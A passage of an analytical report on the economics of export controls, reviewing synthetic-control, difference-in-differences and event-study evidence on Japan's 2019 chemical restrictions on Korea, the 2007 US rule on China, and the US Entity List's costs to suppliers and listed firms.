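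The size of the gap after the rule is a poor guide on its own, because some units were already hard to match before it. Researchers therefore calculate each unit's typical error separately for the periods before and after the rule, by squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. They then divide the later figure by the earlier one. *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023), a study of Hong Kong's 2019 protests, describes the same procedure.

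| Unit | Its synthetic version | Error before | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coating | half solvent, half resin | 1.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Resin | half coating, half dye | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Dye | all resin | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Solvent | all coating | 8.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The dye's error after the rule is slightly larger than the coating's, but its match was just as bad before the rule. The coating has by far the highest ratio of error after the rule to error before it.

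The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rule had no effect. To calculate it, the researcher counts the units whose ratio is at least as high as the coating's, including the coating itself, and divides by the total number of units, N. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/N. Here it is 1/4, or 0.25, and it would still be 0.25 if imports of the coating had stopped completely. Reaching the conventional 5% level takes at least 20 units.

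Lei and Sudijono (2024) point out in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* that the Basque study had only 17 regions, so its p-value could not have gone below 0.059. Abadie's best-known application, a study of California's 1988 tobacco law, covers 39 states and has a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. Lei and Sudijono propose leaving out two units at a time, which produces roughly N² comparisons for N units instead of N. For California, this gives a p-value of 0.024, almost the same.

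The p-value also assumes that each unit was equally likely to face the policy. Governments don't choose the targets of export controls at random, so this assumption is doubtful for most cases in this report. Lei and Sudijono calculate how unequal the probabilities can be before a result stops being significant. California's result would remain significant if each unit's probability were within a factor of about 1.4 of equal chances.

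### When to trust it

The synthetic version has to follow the real unit closely for a long time before the policy. With many donors and few periods before the policy, the formula can find a mixture that matches random ups and downs and then drifts away. *Mediation Analysis Synthetic Control* (2019) recommends also rerunning the analysis without each donor in turn, because the choice of donors can change the result dramatically. If we drop the solvent from the example, the best match is pure resin, which was already far from the coating before the rule, and the estimated fall grows from 7 to 13. The affected unit must also lie within the range of the donors, according to a guide from the Tax Policy Center, an American think tank.

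A different problem would arise if buyers had stocked up on the coating in Q4 in anticipation of the rule. Part of the later fall in purchases would then be due to full warehouses, but it would seem to be caused by the rule.

The policy must also not affect the donors. Suppose buyers switched from the coating to the resin and this added 4 to resin imports. The resin has a weight of one half, so the synthetic coating would be 2 too high and the fall would look 2 larger than it was. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, explain that such spillovers can distort estimates more than in difference-in-differences, because synthetic control gives more weight to donors that resemble the affected unit, and those may be the ones the policy affects most. They find signs that the law in the California study affected other donor states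 as well as Nevada, which had a large weight. Their estimates of the law's effect on smoking in California are smaller than the original ones for the first four years.

The simplest remedy is to drop the affected donors, but they may be the best matches. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps them and corrects for the policy's effect on them. In the example, the average gap is −7 for the coating and +3 for the resin, and each has a weight of one half in the other's synthetic version. If the rule affected both, then

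−7 = effect on coating − ½ × effect on resin

+3 = effect on resin − ½ × effect on coating.

Solving the two equations gives an effect of about −7.3 on the coating and −0.7 on the resin. The resin appeared to rise by 3 mostly because its synthetic version contained the coating, which had fallen.

This only works if the researcher knows which donors the policy may have affected. Cao and Dowd's method needs similar knowledge but includes a test of whether the assumed pattern is wrong. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (Bai and Wang, 2026) also allows a policy to change the common forces that move every unit, such as world demand, but it has to assume a simple form for that change when only a few units are affected. The problem is worst for a policy as large as the US chip controls on China, which disturb every country with a comparable chip industry and so leave no good donor pool.

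### Three methods on the same rule

The main study of the Japanese rule is Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2023), written for RIETI, a research institute attached to the ministry that issued the rule. They combined monthly customs records from January 2017 to May 2021, which classify goods by a six-digit code, with Japanese production statistics and company accounts. Their 2024 revision uses a narrower comparison group and a stricter test.

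The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in Japan's exports of each chemical to Korea with the change in its exports of the same chemical to other countries and of other products to Korea. This removes anything that affected all of Korea's trade with Japan in a given month, such as a lockdown, and anything that affected one product in every country. The second method, an event study, makes the same comparison period by period.

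The third method is synthetic control, which they added because the first overstates its precision when the rule covers only a few products. They built donor pools from Korea's imports of related products and matched each series on every month from January 2018 to June 2019. Korea bought so much photoresist from Japan that no mixture of other imports could equal it, so they measured each series relative to its 2017 level.

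| | Hydrogen fluoride | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's imports from Japan, 2018 | $73 million | $398 million | $37 million |
| Japan's share of Korea's imports | 32% | 88% | 21% |
| Japan's exports to Korea after the rule | down 87.9% | no fall | no fall |
| Donors in the synthetic control | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Lowest possible p-value | 0.048 | 0.11 | 0.059 |

The last row follows from the 1/N rule. Only the hydrogen fluoride test could have reached the 5% level, and only if hydrogen fluoride ranked first of the 21. Makioka and Zhang show the placebos in a chart and describe hydrogen fluoride's fall as one of the most extreme, but do not give its rank. If it ranked second, the p-value would be 0.095.

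### What happened to each chemical

The fall in hydrogen fluoride exports is convincing mainly because it was so large and sudden. The revised study estimates that Japan's exports to Korea in the third quarter of 2019 were 96.8% lower than they would have been without the controls. Makioka and Zhang repeated the calculation 1,000 times on products and countries that the rule didn't cover, and the real fall was far outside the usual range of those results. In the first version of the study, exports were still down by about 85% in 2021. The result also holds if the trends differed nine times as much after July 2019 as they ever had before.

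The synthetic control for hydrogen fluoride has two weaknesses, though the fall is large enough that they matter less. Chinese hydrogen fluoride makes up 38% of the control, and Korean buyers may have replaced Japanese supply with Chinese, which would exaggerate the fall. Another 38% is a group of Japanese chemicals, and Korea's removal from Japan's white list may have reduced imports of them, which would understate the fall.

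Customs data can hardly show an effect on photoresist imports. The rule covered only photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet printing, which is used to make the most advanced chips and was less than 1% of the customs category by weight. Its share by value was probably larger, because it costs $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while Japanese photoresist in Korea averaged about $150. Korean buyers also rushed to import photoresist in July 2019, and that December Japan allowed three-year bulk licences for some sales. A finding of "no fall" in the whole category is therefore weak evidence about the restricted kind. The same applies to fluorinated polyimide, because the rule covered only part of that category too.

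Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the rise came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Korea had started to buy advanced photoresist there. Samsung's new supplier was a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research centre IMEC, so part of this business stayed with a Japanese company. The trade was also small, since Belgium sold Korea only $3.9 million of photoresist in 2018, and ten times that is a tenth of what Japan sold.

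Makioka and Zhang also report that hydrogen fluoride imports rose by 281.5% from the United States and 144.2% from Taiwan. Applied to the 2018 figures, these increases would replace less than a quarter of the lost Japanese supply. The period-by-period results further weaken the evidence that other suppliers replaced Japan. Imports from Taiwan were already rising fast before the rule, and by 2020 they were only slightly above their early 2019 level. Imports from the United States had collapsed in 2018 and early 2019, so the later increase mostly returned them to about their 2017 level. Some of the American supply may have come from Japan, because Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6%.

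### Chips and the machines that make them

The study has no direct measure of Korean chip output, so it uses chip exports instead. The first version found no clear change in exports to any of Korea's main customers. In the revision, Korea's total chip exports fell in the last quarter of 2019 relative to its other exports. But the memory-chip market was in a slump in the second half of that year, and Korea specialises in memory. The calculation for total exports can't separate the effect of the slump from the effect of the rule, and Makioka and Zhang call the result inconclusive.

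Makioka and Zhang attach more weight to chipmaking machines. They attribute a 98.6% fall in Korea's imports of these machines from the Netherlands in the third quarter of 2019 to a shortage of the chemicals the machines need. But companies also postpone buying machines in a slump. Korea's exports of the machines to China rose about eightfold, and they suggest that Samsung and SK Hynix were moving production to their Chinese plants, where the companies could still get the chemicals. This is possible, but these exports had been growing since 2018, and China was already building up its own chip industry when the US restricted Huawei in May 2019.

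### Did it hurt Japan's suppliers?

Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers lost most of their Korean sales, but hydrogen fluoride made up only about a seventh of what Japan sold Korea in the three customs categories. The revised study found no significant fall in Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the world as a whole, but its calculation gives every destination country the same weight, so the finding doesn't show that total sales held up. GRICI, a Japanese research institute, put Korea's share of these exports at 85.9%. If that is right, total sales abroad must have fallen sharply unless the other customers bought several times as much as before.

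Japanese production statistics, by contrast, show no drop in hydrofluoric acid output, but Makioka and Zhang checked this only by looking at a chart. They also looked at four Japanese companies that make the restricted chemicals and have subsidiaries in Korea. The parent companies' sales grew by 16.3% in 2018 and then fell for three years, though those figures include everything the companies sell, and two of the three years were pandemic years. The Korean subsidiaries' average sales were 55.7% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018. Japan lost some production, but the companies kept part of the business by moving it to Korea.

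### Did it push Korea to make its own?

In August 2019 the Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop 100 strategic products at home, including the three chemicals. The spending was a response to the rule, so it is a mediator and counts as part of the rule's effect.

The chip market is a confounder. Sales at four major Korean producers rose 38.7% between the same two periods, but they had been rising before the rule. Sales growth slowed to 2.9% in 2020 and jumped to 33.1% in 2021, when the pandemic had raised demand for chips worldwide. The producers' investment is better evidence because it grew much faster from 2020 on, although the boom would have encouraged that too. Makioka and Zhang did not compare these companies with similar ones elsewhere.

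*Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) studied listed Korean companies in more detail. Those able to make the restricted chemicals expanded their factories and sold more, but did not spend more on research. Subsidised companies became more profitable, but the paper found no evidence that the subsidies increased research. These results are consistent with the controls speeding up production that Korea could nearly manage already. In January 2020 the Korean government announced that one producer, Soulbrain, could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of very high purity, a capability few companies could develop from nothing in six months.

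The pandemic can't explain the collapse in South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which came months earlier, and a slump in memory chips would not have cut imports from one country by more than 90% at once. But the pandemic and the slump do make it harder to attribute what happened in 2020 and 2021 to the rule. Japan lifted the special licensing for all three chemicals in March 2023, almost two years after the study's data end. Checking whether Korean buyers then went back to Japanese hydrogen fluoride would be a good test of how long the damage lasted.

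## The 2007 US rule on exports to China: controlled products compared with spared ones

Japan's 2019 rule covered only three chemicals, which left Makioka and Zhang with few restricted products to study. A US rule of June 2007 covered dozens, and American officials had shortened the list after publishing a longer draft. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported goods dropped from the draft. The first group later spent more on research and filed more patents. This is the strongest evidence so far that an export control raised innovation in the country it targeted, though several parts of it are weaker than they appear from the headline figures.

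### From 47 entries to 31

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export controls, wanted trade with Chinese civilian buyers to grow without strengthening China's armed forces. In July 2006 it published a draft rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006). The draft proposed requiring a licence for certain goods, software and technology that had not needed one, if the exporter knew that the Chinese buyer intended a military use.

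The Bureau of Industry and Security received 57 comments, many arguing that China already made these goods or could buy them elsewhere. Officials reviewed the list and cut it from 47 entries to 31 (*Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls*, 2007).

Of the 47 entries, 26 were physical goods, and officials spared 9 of them. The 26 goods correspond to 77 product categories in customs statistics. Of these categories, 59 stayed under control and 18 were spared. The controlled categories include jet engines, lathes, lasers and telephone switching equipment, and the spared ones include textile machinery, multimeters and diagnostic reagents.

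Liu and colleagues sorted about 10,400 Chinese manufacturers by their imports before 2007. They counted a company as exposed if it had imported anything in the 59 controlled categories. The comparison companies had imported something in the 18 spared categories but nothing in the 59. They used difference-in-differences on data from 2000 to 2013, comparing companies in the same county in the same year. Comparing within counties matters because many Chinese local governments paid companies to file patents.

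### More patents, slightly smaller companies

| Outcome in a year | Companies with any, before 2007 | Change in that share (percentage points) | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
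| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |

The increase in research appeared within two years, and patenting was still higher six years after the rule. But sales fell by 3.4% and capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison companies. The estimates for profits and employment were too imprecise to be useful.

Patents unrelated to the controlled goods also rose, by 41.6%. Liu and colleagues think companies adapted broadly rather than just replacing what they had lost. Alternatively, the exposed companies may have been becoming more inventive for reasons that had nothing to do with the rule.

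Jaya Wen, one of the study's authors, presented it to the public in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026), an article written with Michael Blanding. The title overstates what the study can show. Chinese patent applications rose from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s to nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024). The study can't explain that national surge because its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts whatever growth the two groups had in common.

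### Percentages of very small numbers

The largest figure in the study concerns Chinese companies that supplied the importers. Their patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361%. The average before 2007 was about 0.02 a year per supplier, and the estimated effect was an extra 0.072:

(0.02 + 0.072) / 0.02 = 4.6, an increase of about 360%.

For the 1,321 suppliers of controlled goods, that means going from roughly 26 related patents a year to roughly 120. If they had averaged 2 patents each beforehand, the same increase of 0.072 patents per supplier would have been only 3.6%. The reported average of 0.02 is also rounded, so the true figure could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the increase anything from about 290% to 480%. The share of suppliers filing any related patent is more informative. It rose by 4.4 percentage points, from about 2%.

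The figure for research spending has a different problem. Most companies reported no research spending, and zero has no logarithm. Liu and colleagues therefore used a similar function that is defined at zero:

asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1)).

For large numbers this behaves like a logarithm, so recording spending in a unit a thousand times smaller adds about 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000) for every company that spends anything and zero for the rest. The rule appeared to raise the share of companies with any research spending by 0.036, so the change of unit would add 0.036 × 6.9 = 0.25 to the estimated effect of 0.395. The published increase of 49% would become about 90%, even though actual spending would be the same. The 3.6-point rise in the share of companies doing research is a safer figure because it doesn't depend on the unit.

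### Did imports really fall by 89.5%?

A fall this large is surprising for such a narrow rule. The controlled categories made up about 6.2% of China's imports from the US before 2007. American exports to China were worth about $41 billion in 2005, so exports in those categories were worth roughly $2.5 billion a year. But the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about $5 million of goods a year to need new licences.

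The customs categories are also much broader than the rule. For example, the rule covered bearings that work above 300 °C, but the study treats every importer of ball bearings as exposed. Its list of controlled products includes headphones.

Liu and colleagues explain that exporters were liable if they should have known about a military use, so many avoided risky sales. That probably happened, but part of the fall in imports may come from how they sorted the companies. A factory that bought one American lathe in 2004, expecting it to last fifteen years, would count as exposed, yet it would probably not have bought another in 2008 even without the rule. The comparison companies had, by definition, never imported controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of those goods could only rise. The gap between the groups would therefore have narrowed from 2007 even without a rule.

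This would also explain why exposed companies became less likely to import the controlled goods from other countries. The rule did not bind foreign manufacturers, and some European governments had said they would not adopt similar controls, so one would expect companies that lost American suppliers to buy more from others.

A second analysis in the study compares products instead of companies, which largely avoids the problem. It also shows lower imports of controlled goods after 2007, but only three of its six estimates are statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The controlled categories' share of all Chinese imports from the US also fell. The rule probably reduced imports, but by much less than 89.5%.

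The companies were not sorted by their patents, so the same flaw does not directly affect the results on innovation. It does make those results harder to explain, because a smaller loss is a less plausible cause of a 41% rise in patenting.

### Why officials spared some goods

Goods that officials nearly controlled make a better comparison than goods they never considered. Before the rule, companies importing the spared goods resembled those exposed to the controls more than Chinese manufacturers in general did. But officials chose which goods to control mainly by their military uses, and also considered how easily China could get them elsewhere and the volume of American sales to China. They gave more weight to production inside China than to production in allied countries. The controlled goods were therefore often ones that China could not yet make well, and Chinese companies in those fields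 may have been about to catch up anyway.

Chinese policy could have had the same effect. In February 2006, China published a science and technology plan for 2006–2020 whose priority projects included advanced machine tools, large aircraft and broadband wireless networks. The plan is a confounder because it came five months before the draft rule. Fifteen of the 59 controlled categories are machine tools for working metal, compared with one of the 18 spared categories. Another five controlled categories are jet and propeller engines and their parts, and none of the spared categories are. The plan's priorities don't match the controls exactly, since the plan also supported chipmaking equipment and some instruments for inspecting chips were spared.

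Soon afterwards, China changed its tax system so that from 2008 companies certified as high-tech paid 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%. To qualify, a company had to work in a listed field, spend a minimum share of its sales on research and own intellectual property. The tax break therefore rewarded the things that Liu and colleagues measured. Companies in both groups could apply, so it would distort the comparison only if a larger share of the exposed companies qualified, which seems likely given the goods they used.

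Liu and colleagues adjusted for state ownership, market concentration, trade and tariffs, and the results barely changed, but none of these adjustments accounts for which industries the government was supporting. A stronger test would compare exposed and unexposed companies within the same industry in the same year, or use records of which companies received grants and tax certificates.

Two other problems would make the estimated effect too small. Importers of the spared goods had seen them on the draft list, and may have started their own research in case officials changed their minds. Exposed companies may also have started early, since the draft was public for eleven months before the rule took effect. Half of the study's base year, 2006, came after the draft.

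### How the results hold up under other methods

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis in two ways. First, they paired each exposed company with a comparison company that had similar sales, staff, research and patents before 2007. Second, they used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison companies so that their earlier trend parallels that of the exposed companies, then compares how the two groups changed.

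| Percentage-point change in the share of companies with any | Main analysis | Matched pairs | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +3.6 | +2.2 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Patent applications | +2.8 | +5.3 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Related patent applications | +1.1 | +6.7 | +1.2 |
| Unrelated patent applications | +2.9 | +5.7 | +1.4 (not significant) |

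The paper attributes the weaker results in the last column to a smaller sample, because the method needs companies with complete records and could use only about a third of the data. The smaller sample explains the wider margins of error, but not why the estimated effect on all patents is about half as large. The matched companies also aren't typical. About 59% of them filed a patent in an average year before 2007, compared with 12% in the main sample.

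Only the rise in related patents is significant in all three versions. It is also the result one would most expect if the rule caused companies to replace what they had lost.

The margins of error are probably too narrow in every version, for the same reason as in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They are calculated as if the 10,400 companies were independent, but American officials made only 26 decisions about physical goods. A good decade for the telecoms industry, for example, would have helped hundreds of exposed companies at once. A researcher could account for this with a placebo test. There are about three million ways to choose 9 spared goods out of 26, and repeating the analysis for a few thousand of them would show how often a difference as large as 2.8 points turns up by chance.

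### Suppliers chosen from later records

The supplier results have a further weakness. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which are available only from 2014, and assumed that the same companies had been suppliers since 2000. The 2014 records would include a Chinese company that learned to make a controlled part in 2010 and won customers with it, but not one that tried and failed. Choosing suppliers this way could produce a rise in related patents even if the rule had no effect on the average company.

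Neither the suppliers' research spending nor their total number of patents rose significantly. Their related patents began to increase in 2007, although the rule took effect only in June of that year. Six months is very little time to notice a shortage, develop a replacement and apply for a patent. Some suppliers may have patented things they already knew how to make, once there was a market for them.

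### What a patent measures

Companies file patent applications to gain legal protection for their products, but also to qualify for tax breaks or impress investors. The study's totals include utility models, a Chinese type of patent for smaller improvements that is easier to get. To guard against copied or trivial inventions, Liu and colleagues separately counted only the invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted, and these also rose after 2007. A patented invention may never become a product, and the fall in sales suggests that the new patents didn't quickly make up for the lost imports.

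Companies can also invent without patenting. According to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation Incentives*, a study of US sanctions, firms switch from patents to secrecy when the law protects patents less well. A fall in patents could therefore mean that companies had become more secretive.

Secrecy matters most for judging whether the rule backfired in the strict sense. The rule was meant to keep American goods from strengthening China's armed forces, and military inventions are the least likely to appear in public patent records. The increase in patenting came from private companies, while China's main arms manufacturers are state-owned. The study has only 972 yearly observations of state-owned companies, too few to detect an effect. The rule may have backfired if private companies' new skills eventually reached the armed forces, but the study doesn't follow the inventions that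 far.

### Patent studies since 2018

Since 2018 the US has relied much more on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Cao and colleagues matched Chinese companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with similar companies that were not on it. Listed companies filed 9.9% fewer patents afterwards, or 14.0% fewer when the researchers adjusted for quality using citations.

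The fall in patenting came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while patenting rose among the others. Lost collaboration may explain much of the difference from the 2007 result, because the 2007 rule mainly restricted goods, whereas listing a company also discourages Americans from working with it. A company that can't buy a machine has a reason to invent a replacement, but losing its research partners may make it less able to invent anything.

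Cao and colleagues also dealt more thoroughly with companies that filed no patents. They separately analysed whether companies patented at all and how many patents the patenting companies filed, and then used a statistical model designed for counts. They found a fall in patenting with each approach.

In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) concluded the opposite, that listed companies patented more. They marked the paper as very preliminary, so the World Bank result deserves more weight for now.

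The studies agree more about companies further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found a small rise in patenting in fields that supply knowledge to the sanctioned ones. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, found more original inventions among upstream companies, although sanctioned companies and their customers suffered. They also found that technological decoupling led Chinese companies to patent more and earn less, much as the 2007 study found more patents and lower sales. China was paying its companies to replace foreign suppliers throughout this period, which could confound all of these studies.

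Sanctions in general seem to reduce innovation. Wen, Zhao and Chang, in *The impact of international sanctions on innovation of target countries*, found a negative effect across 91 countries between 1988 and 2016. But a typical sanction in such a sample is much broader than a licence rule for machine tools, and few of the targets had an economy like China's.

#### Patents that cross borders

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied how often Americans applied for patents in China and Chinese applicants applied in the US. They dated the start of the conflict to January 2018, when the US imposed new tariffs. Overall, American applications in China fell by about 5% and Chinese applications in the US hardly changed. The paper emphasises much larger falls, of 66% and 45%, in about a tenth of some 39,000 fields of technology.

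Those larger falls are much less impressive than they look. A computer program sorted the fields into three groups by how much their applications had changed, so one group was almost certain to show a large fall, and another showed a large rise. The 66% and 45% are logarithmic changes, equivalent to falls of about 48% and 36% below a continuing upward trend. If that trend is monthly, like the data, Chinese applications in the US in the affected fields were on average about as high after January 2018 as before. Growth may still have slowed, but the conflict may not have caused it.

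Cross-border patent applications are a poor measure of how much a country invents. An American company may stop filing in China just because it has given up on selling there.

#### China's growing reliance on its own science

Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, searched earlier research papers for scientific phrases from 6.4 million Chinese patents. Papers produced in China made up 1% of the matches in 2000 and 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17%, and China overtook the US in 2021. But Chinese inventors still draw heavily on older American ideas. Of the phrases more than ten years old, 41% first appeared in American papers and 3% in Chinese ones.

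Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting access to American science is becoming less effective. That is a reasonable inference about future restrictions, but it doesn't show that past restrictions made China more self-reliant. The change began well before 2018, and as Chinese scientists publish more, their papers will contain more of the matching phrases with or without restrictions. Their results do show how fast the change was already happening before 2018. Crediting restrictions with all the growth since then assumes that a two-decade-old trend would otherwise have stopped.

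### From machine tools to AI chips

The 2007 rule is a weak guide to the effect of recent chip controls. It let Chinese companies keep buying for civilian purposes, and it left other countries free to sell. The controls that began in October 2022 apply to the most advanced chips whether the buyer is military or civilian, and Japan and the Netherlands now restrict chipmaking machines too. These restrictions give Chinese companies a much stronger reason to develop replacements but make them much harder to develop. A company that can't buy an American lathe can improve a Chinese one, but it has no comparable Chinese machine to start from if it needs to replace the most advanced chip-printing machines.

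*Throwing sand in the chips* provides good evidence for the first step in the argument, that recent controls have reduced American chip exports. The 2007 study adds some evidence for the second step, that companies which lose a supplier look for technical solutions. Liu and colleagues leave open whether those solutions led to lasting gains in technology or productivity, and the argument about chips depends on that step. Chinese chip companies would probably file more patents whether the controls were helping them catch up or forcing them to reinvent, slowly and at great expense, what they could once buy.

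## The US Entity List: costs to American suppliers and to listed Chinese firms

When the US Commerce Department puts a Chinese company on its Entity List, the company's American suppliers lose a customer. Critics argue that the lost sales weaken the companies whose technology the government wants to protect. Researchers have looked for damage to both the suppliers and the listed firms in share prices, company accounts and trade statistics, and their results depend heavily on which companies or countries they compare.

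### How the list works

When an American company applies for a licence to sell to a listed Chinese company, officials usually begin with a "presumption of denial". The licence requirement also covers some goods made abroad with American parts, software or technology. The list began in 1997 to keep goods from organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction, and officials later extended it to organisations acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. They added Huawei in May 2019 for breaking US sanctions on Iran, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in December 2020 for its military ties.

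US officials added 308 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in 2024, but never more than 25 in any year before 2018. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, count 1,097 Chinese names among the 3,313 on the list.

The argument that the list harms the United States is that American suppliers lose their listed customers, fail to find others, earn less, invest less in new technology and finally fall behind foreign rivals. The early steps are costs, and only the last would be a backfire if the list's aim is continued American leadership in strategic technology, which is the government's stated aim for its export controls in general.

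### What a share price can show

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so bad news can lower the price long before any loss appears in the accounts. An event study measures this reaction. Shares also move for many other reasons, so the researcher first estimates the return that the shares would have had without the news. The simplest formula is

expected return = a + b × market return,

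where b is how strongly the share usually moves with the market and a is its average return when the market is flat. The researcher estimates both from an earlier period. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the running total over a chosen window of days.

Suppose officials list a Chinese customer of an American supplier worth $10 billion, and that a is 0 and b is 1.2.

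| Trading day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.2% | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Next day | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% |
| Day after | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.5% | +0.3% | −2.5% |

The estimated loss is 2.5%, or $250 million. This is more than the shares' actual fall of about 1.9% because the market rose over the three days and the shares should have risen with it.

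A longer window is more likely to capture a slow reaction but also includes more unrelated news. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, the running total varies by about 2 × √3 = 3.5% over three days and 2 × √21 = 9.2% over 21 days. A fall of 2.5% at one company is weak evidence, so researchers average over many events.

An event study shows how investors changed their expectations during the event window. If they had already expected the listing, the measured effect is too small. If the listing also made them fear further listings or Chinese retaliation, the effect includes those fears. Investors can be wrong, so showing lasting harm requires the firms' later financial accounts.

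### The $130 billion estimate

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a supply-chain database to find American companies that sold to Chinese organisations on the Entity List or two similar lists. They analysed 250 events involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. Their formula for expected returns allows for the usual differences in returns between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

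The suppliers' cumulative abnormal return averaged −2.5% over the announcement day and the next 20 trading days, and most of the fall came in the first few days. Crosignani and colleagues put the average loss at $857 million per supplier and multiplied it by 156 to get a total of about $130 billion.

The total loss is much less certain than the finding that shares fell. The tables in the study's first version, Crosignani, Han and colleagues' *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), show that the results had a standard deviation of 10.3 points and that the supplier gained 2.4% or more in a quarter of the events. If the events were independent, the margin of error around the average would be about 1.3 points either way, which puts the total between roughly $60 billion and $200 billion. The true margin is probably wider, because many suppliers sold to the same Chinese customers and most worked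 in similar industries.

The conversion into dollars is another problem. A loss of $857 million is 2.5% of a company worth $34 billion, but the 2.5% average weights small and large suppliers equally. Half of the yearly observations of affected suppliers show assets below $1.9 billion, while the mean is $15 billion. If the largest suppliers lost a smaller percentage because one Chinese customer mattered less to them, the total is too high. However, the total counts only one loss per supplier, although many suppliers went through several events, which could make it too low. Adding up each company's own losses in dollars would avoid both problems.

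Shares had also fallen by an average of 1.1% in the ten days before the announcements, or 0.7% with a more detailed formula. The first figure is borderline statistically significant and the second is not significant. If news of the listings leaked, the estimate leaves out part of the effect. If the shares were falling because of general tension with China, some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

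### Sales, jobs and loans

Crosignani and colleagues also followed the suppliers' accounts for three years after a listing. They compared 126 affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Because officials listed customers in different years, an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation would sometimes compare suppliers hit in 2019 with suppliers hit in 2016, which might still be losing sales. The study avoids this by comparing the suppliers affected in each round of listings only with companies whose customers had not yet been listed, and then combining the results.

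| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Cash flow | down by a fifth of its average |
| Operating profit | down by a quarter of its average |
| Capital spending | no significant change |

Banks also lent less to affected suppliers, charged them more and gave them less time to repay. The reduction came from fixed-term loans, while credit lines hardly changed. Total lending fell by an estimated 13%, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

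The claim that controls erode American leadership depends partly on whether they reduce capital spending. The first version of the study estimated a small increase, with a margin of error that makes a cut of more than a few percent unlikely. But capital spending covers factories and machines, and the study doesn't report research spending, which matters more to a chip designer.

The suppliers pulled back from China further than the law required. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and did not replace the lost customers at home or in allied countries. The paper also reports that they formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. The coefficients in its first version, −0.472 and −0.523 on a logarithmic scale, imply falls of 1 − e^(−0.472) = 38% and 41%. Leaving out the minus sign gives e^0.472 − 1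 = 60% and 69%. The same error explains why the first version reported an 8.6% fall in revenue from a coefficient that implies 8.0%.

A more serious problem is how the study chose its suppliers. When officials listed several branches of the same Chinese customer at different times, Crosignani and colleagues kept a supplier only if its shares had reacted worst to the first listing, which excluded 17 of 156 cases. The rule was meant to remove listings that hardly mattered, but it selects affected suppliers partly by their share reaction, a measure of harm. The paper reports similar but noisier results without the rule.

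The tariff war of 2018–2019 could also have hurt the affected suppliers more than the comparison exporters, even though the tariffs applied to everyone, because Chinese companies made up 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers and 5.8% of the comparison exporters' customers. The two groups had similar trends before the listings, but that can't separate the effects of the tariffs from the effects of listings that came at about the same time.

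Evidence from the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia also suggests that export controls hurt American suppliers. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that affected American firms exported less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. The collapse of Russia's currency later that year would have reduced sales there anyway, but it less obviously explains the drop in exports to other countries.

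### Listed companies shrank

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, studied the effects on listed Chinese firms using company accounts from 2012 to 2024. They compared companies listed in a given year with companies not yet listed, giving more weight to those that had most resembled the listed companies beforehand. Of 1,227 listed companies, they found accounts for 660 and had enough data for 149.

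| Outcome for listed companies | Average change over five years |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
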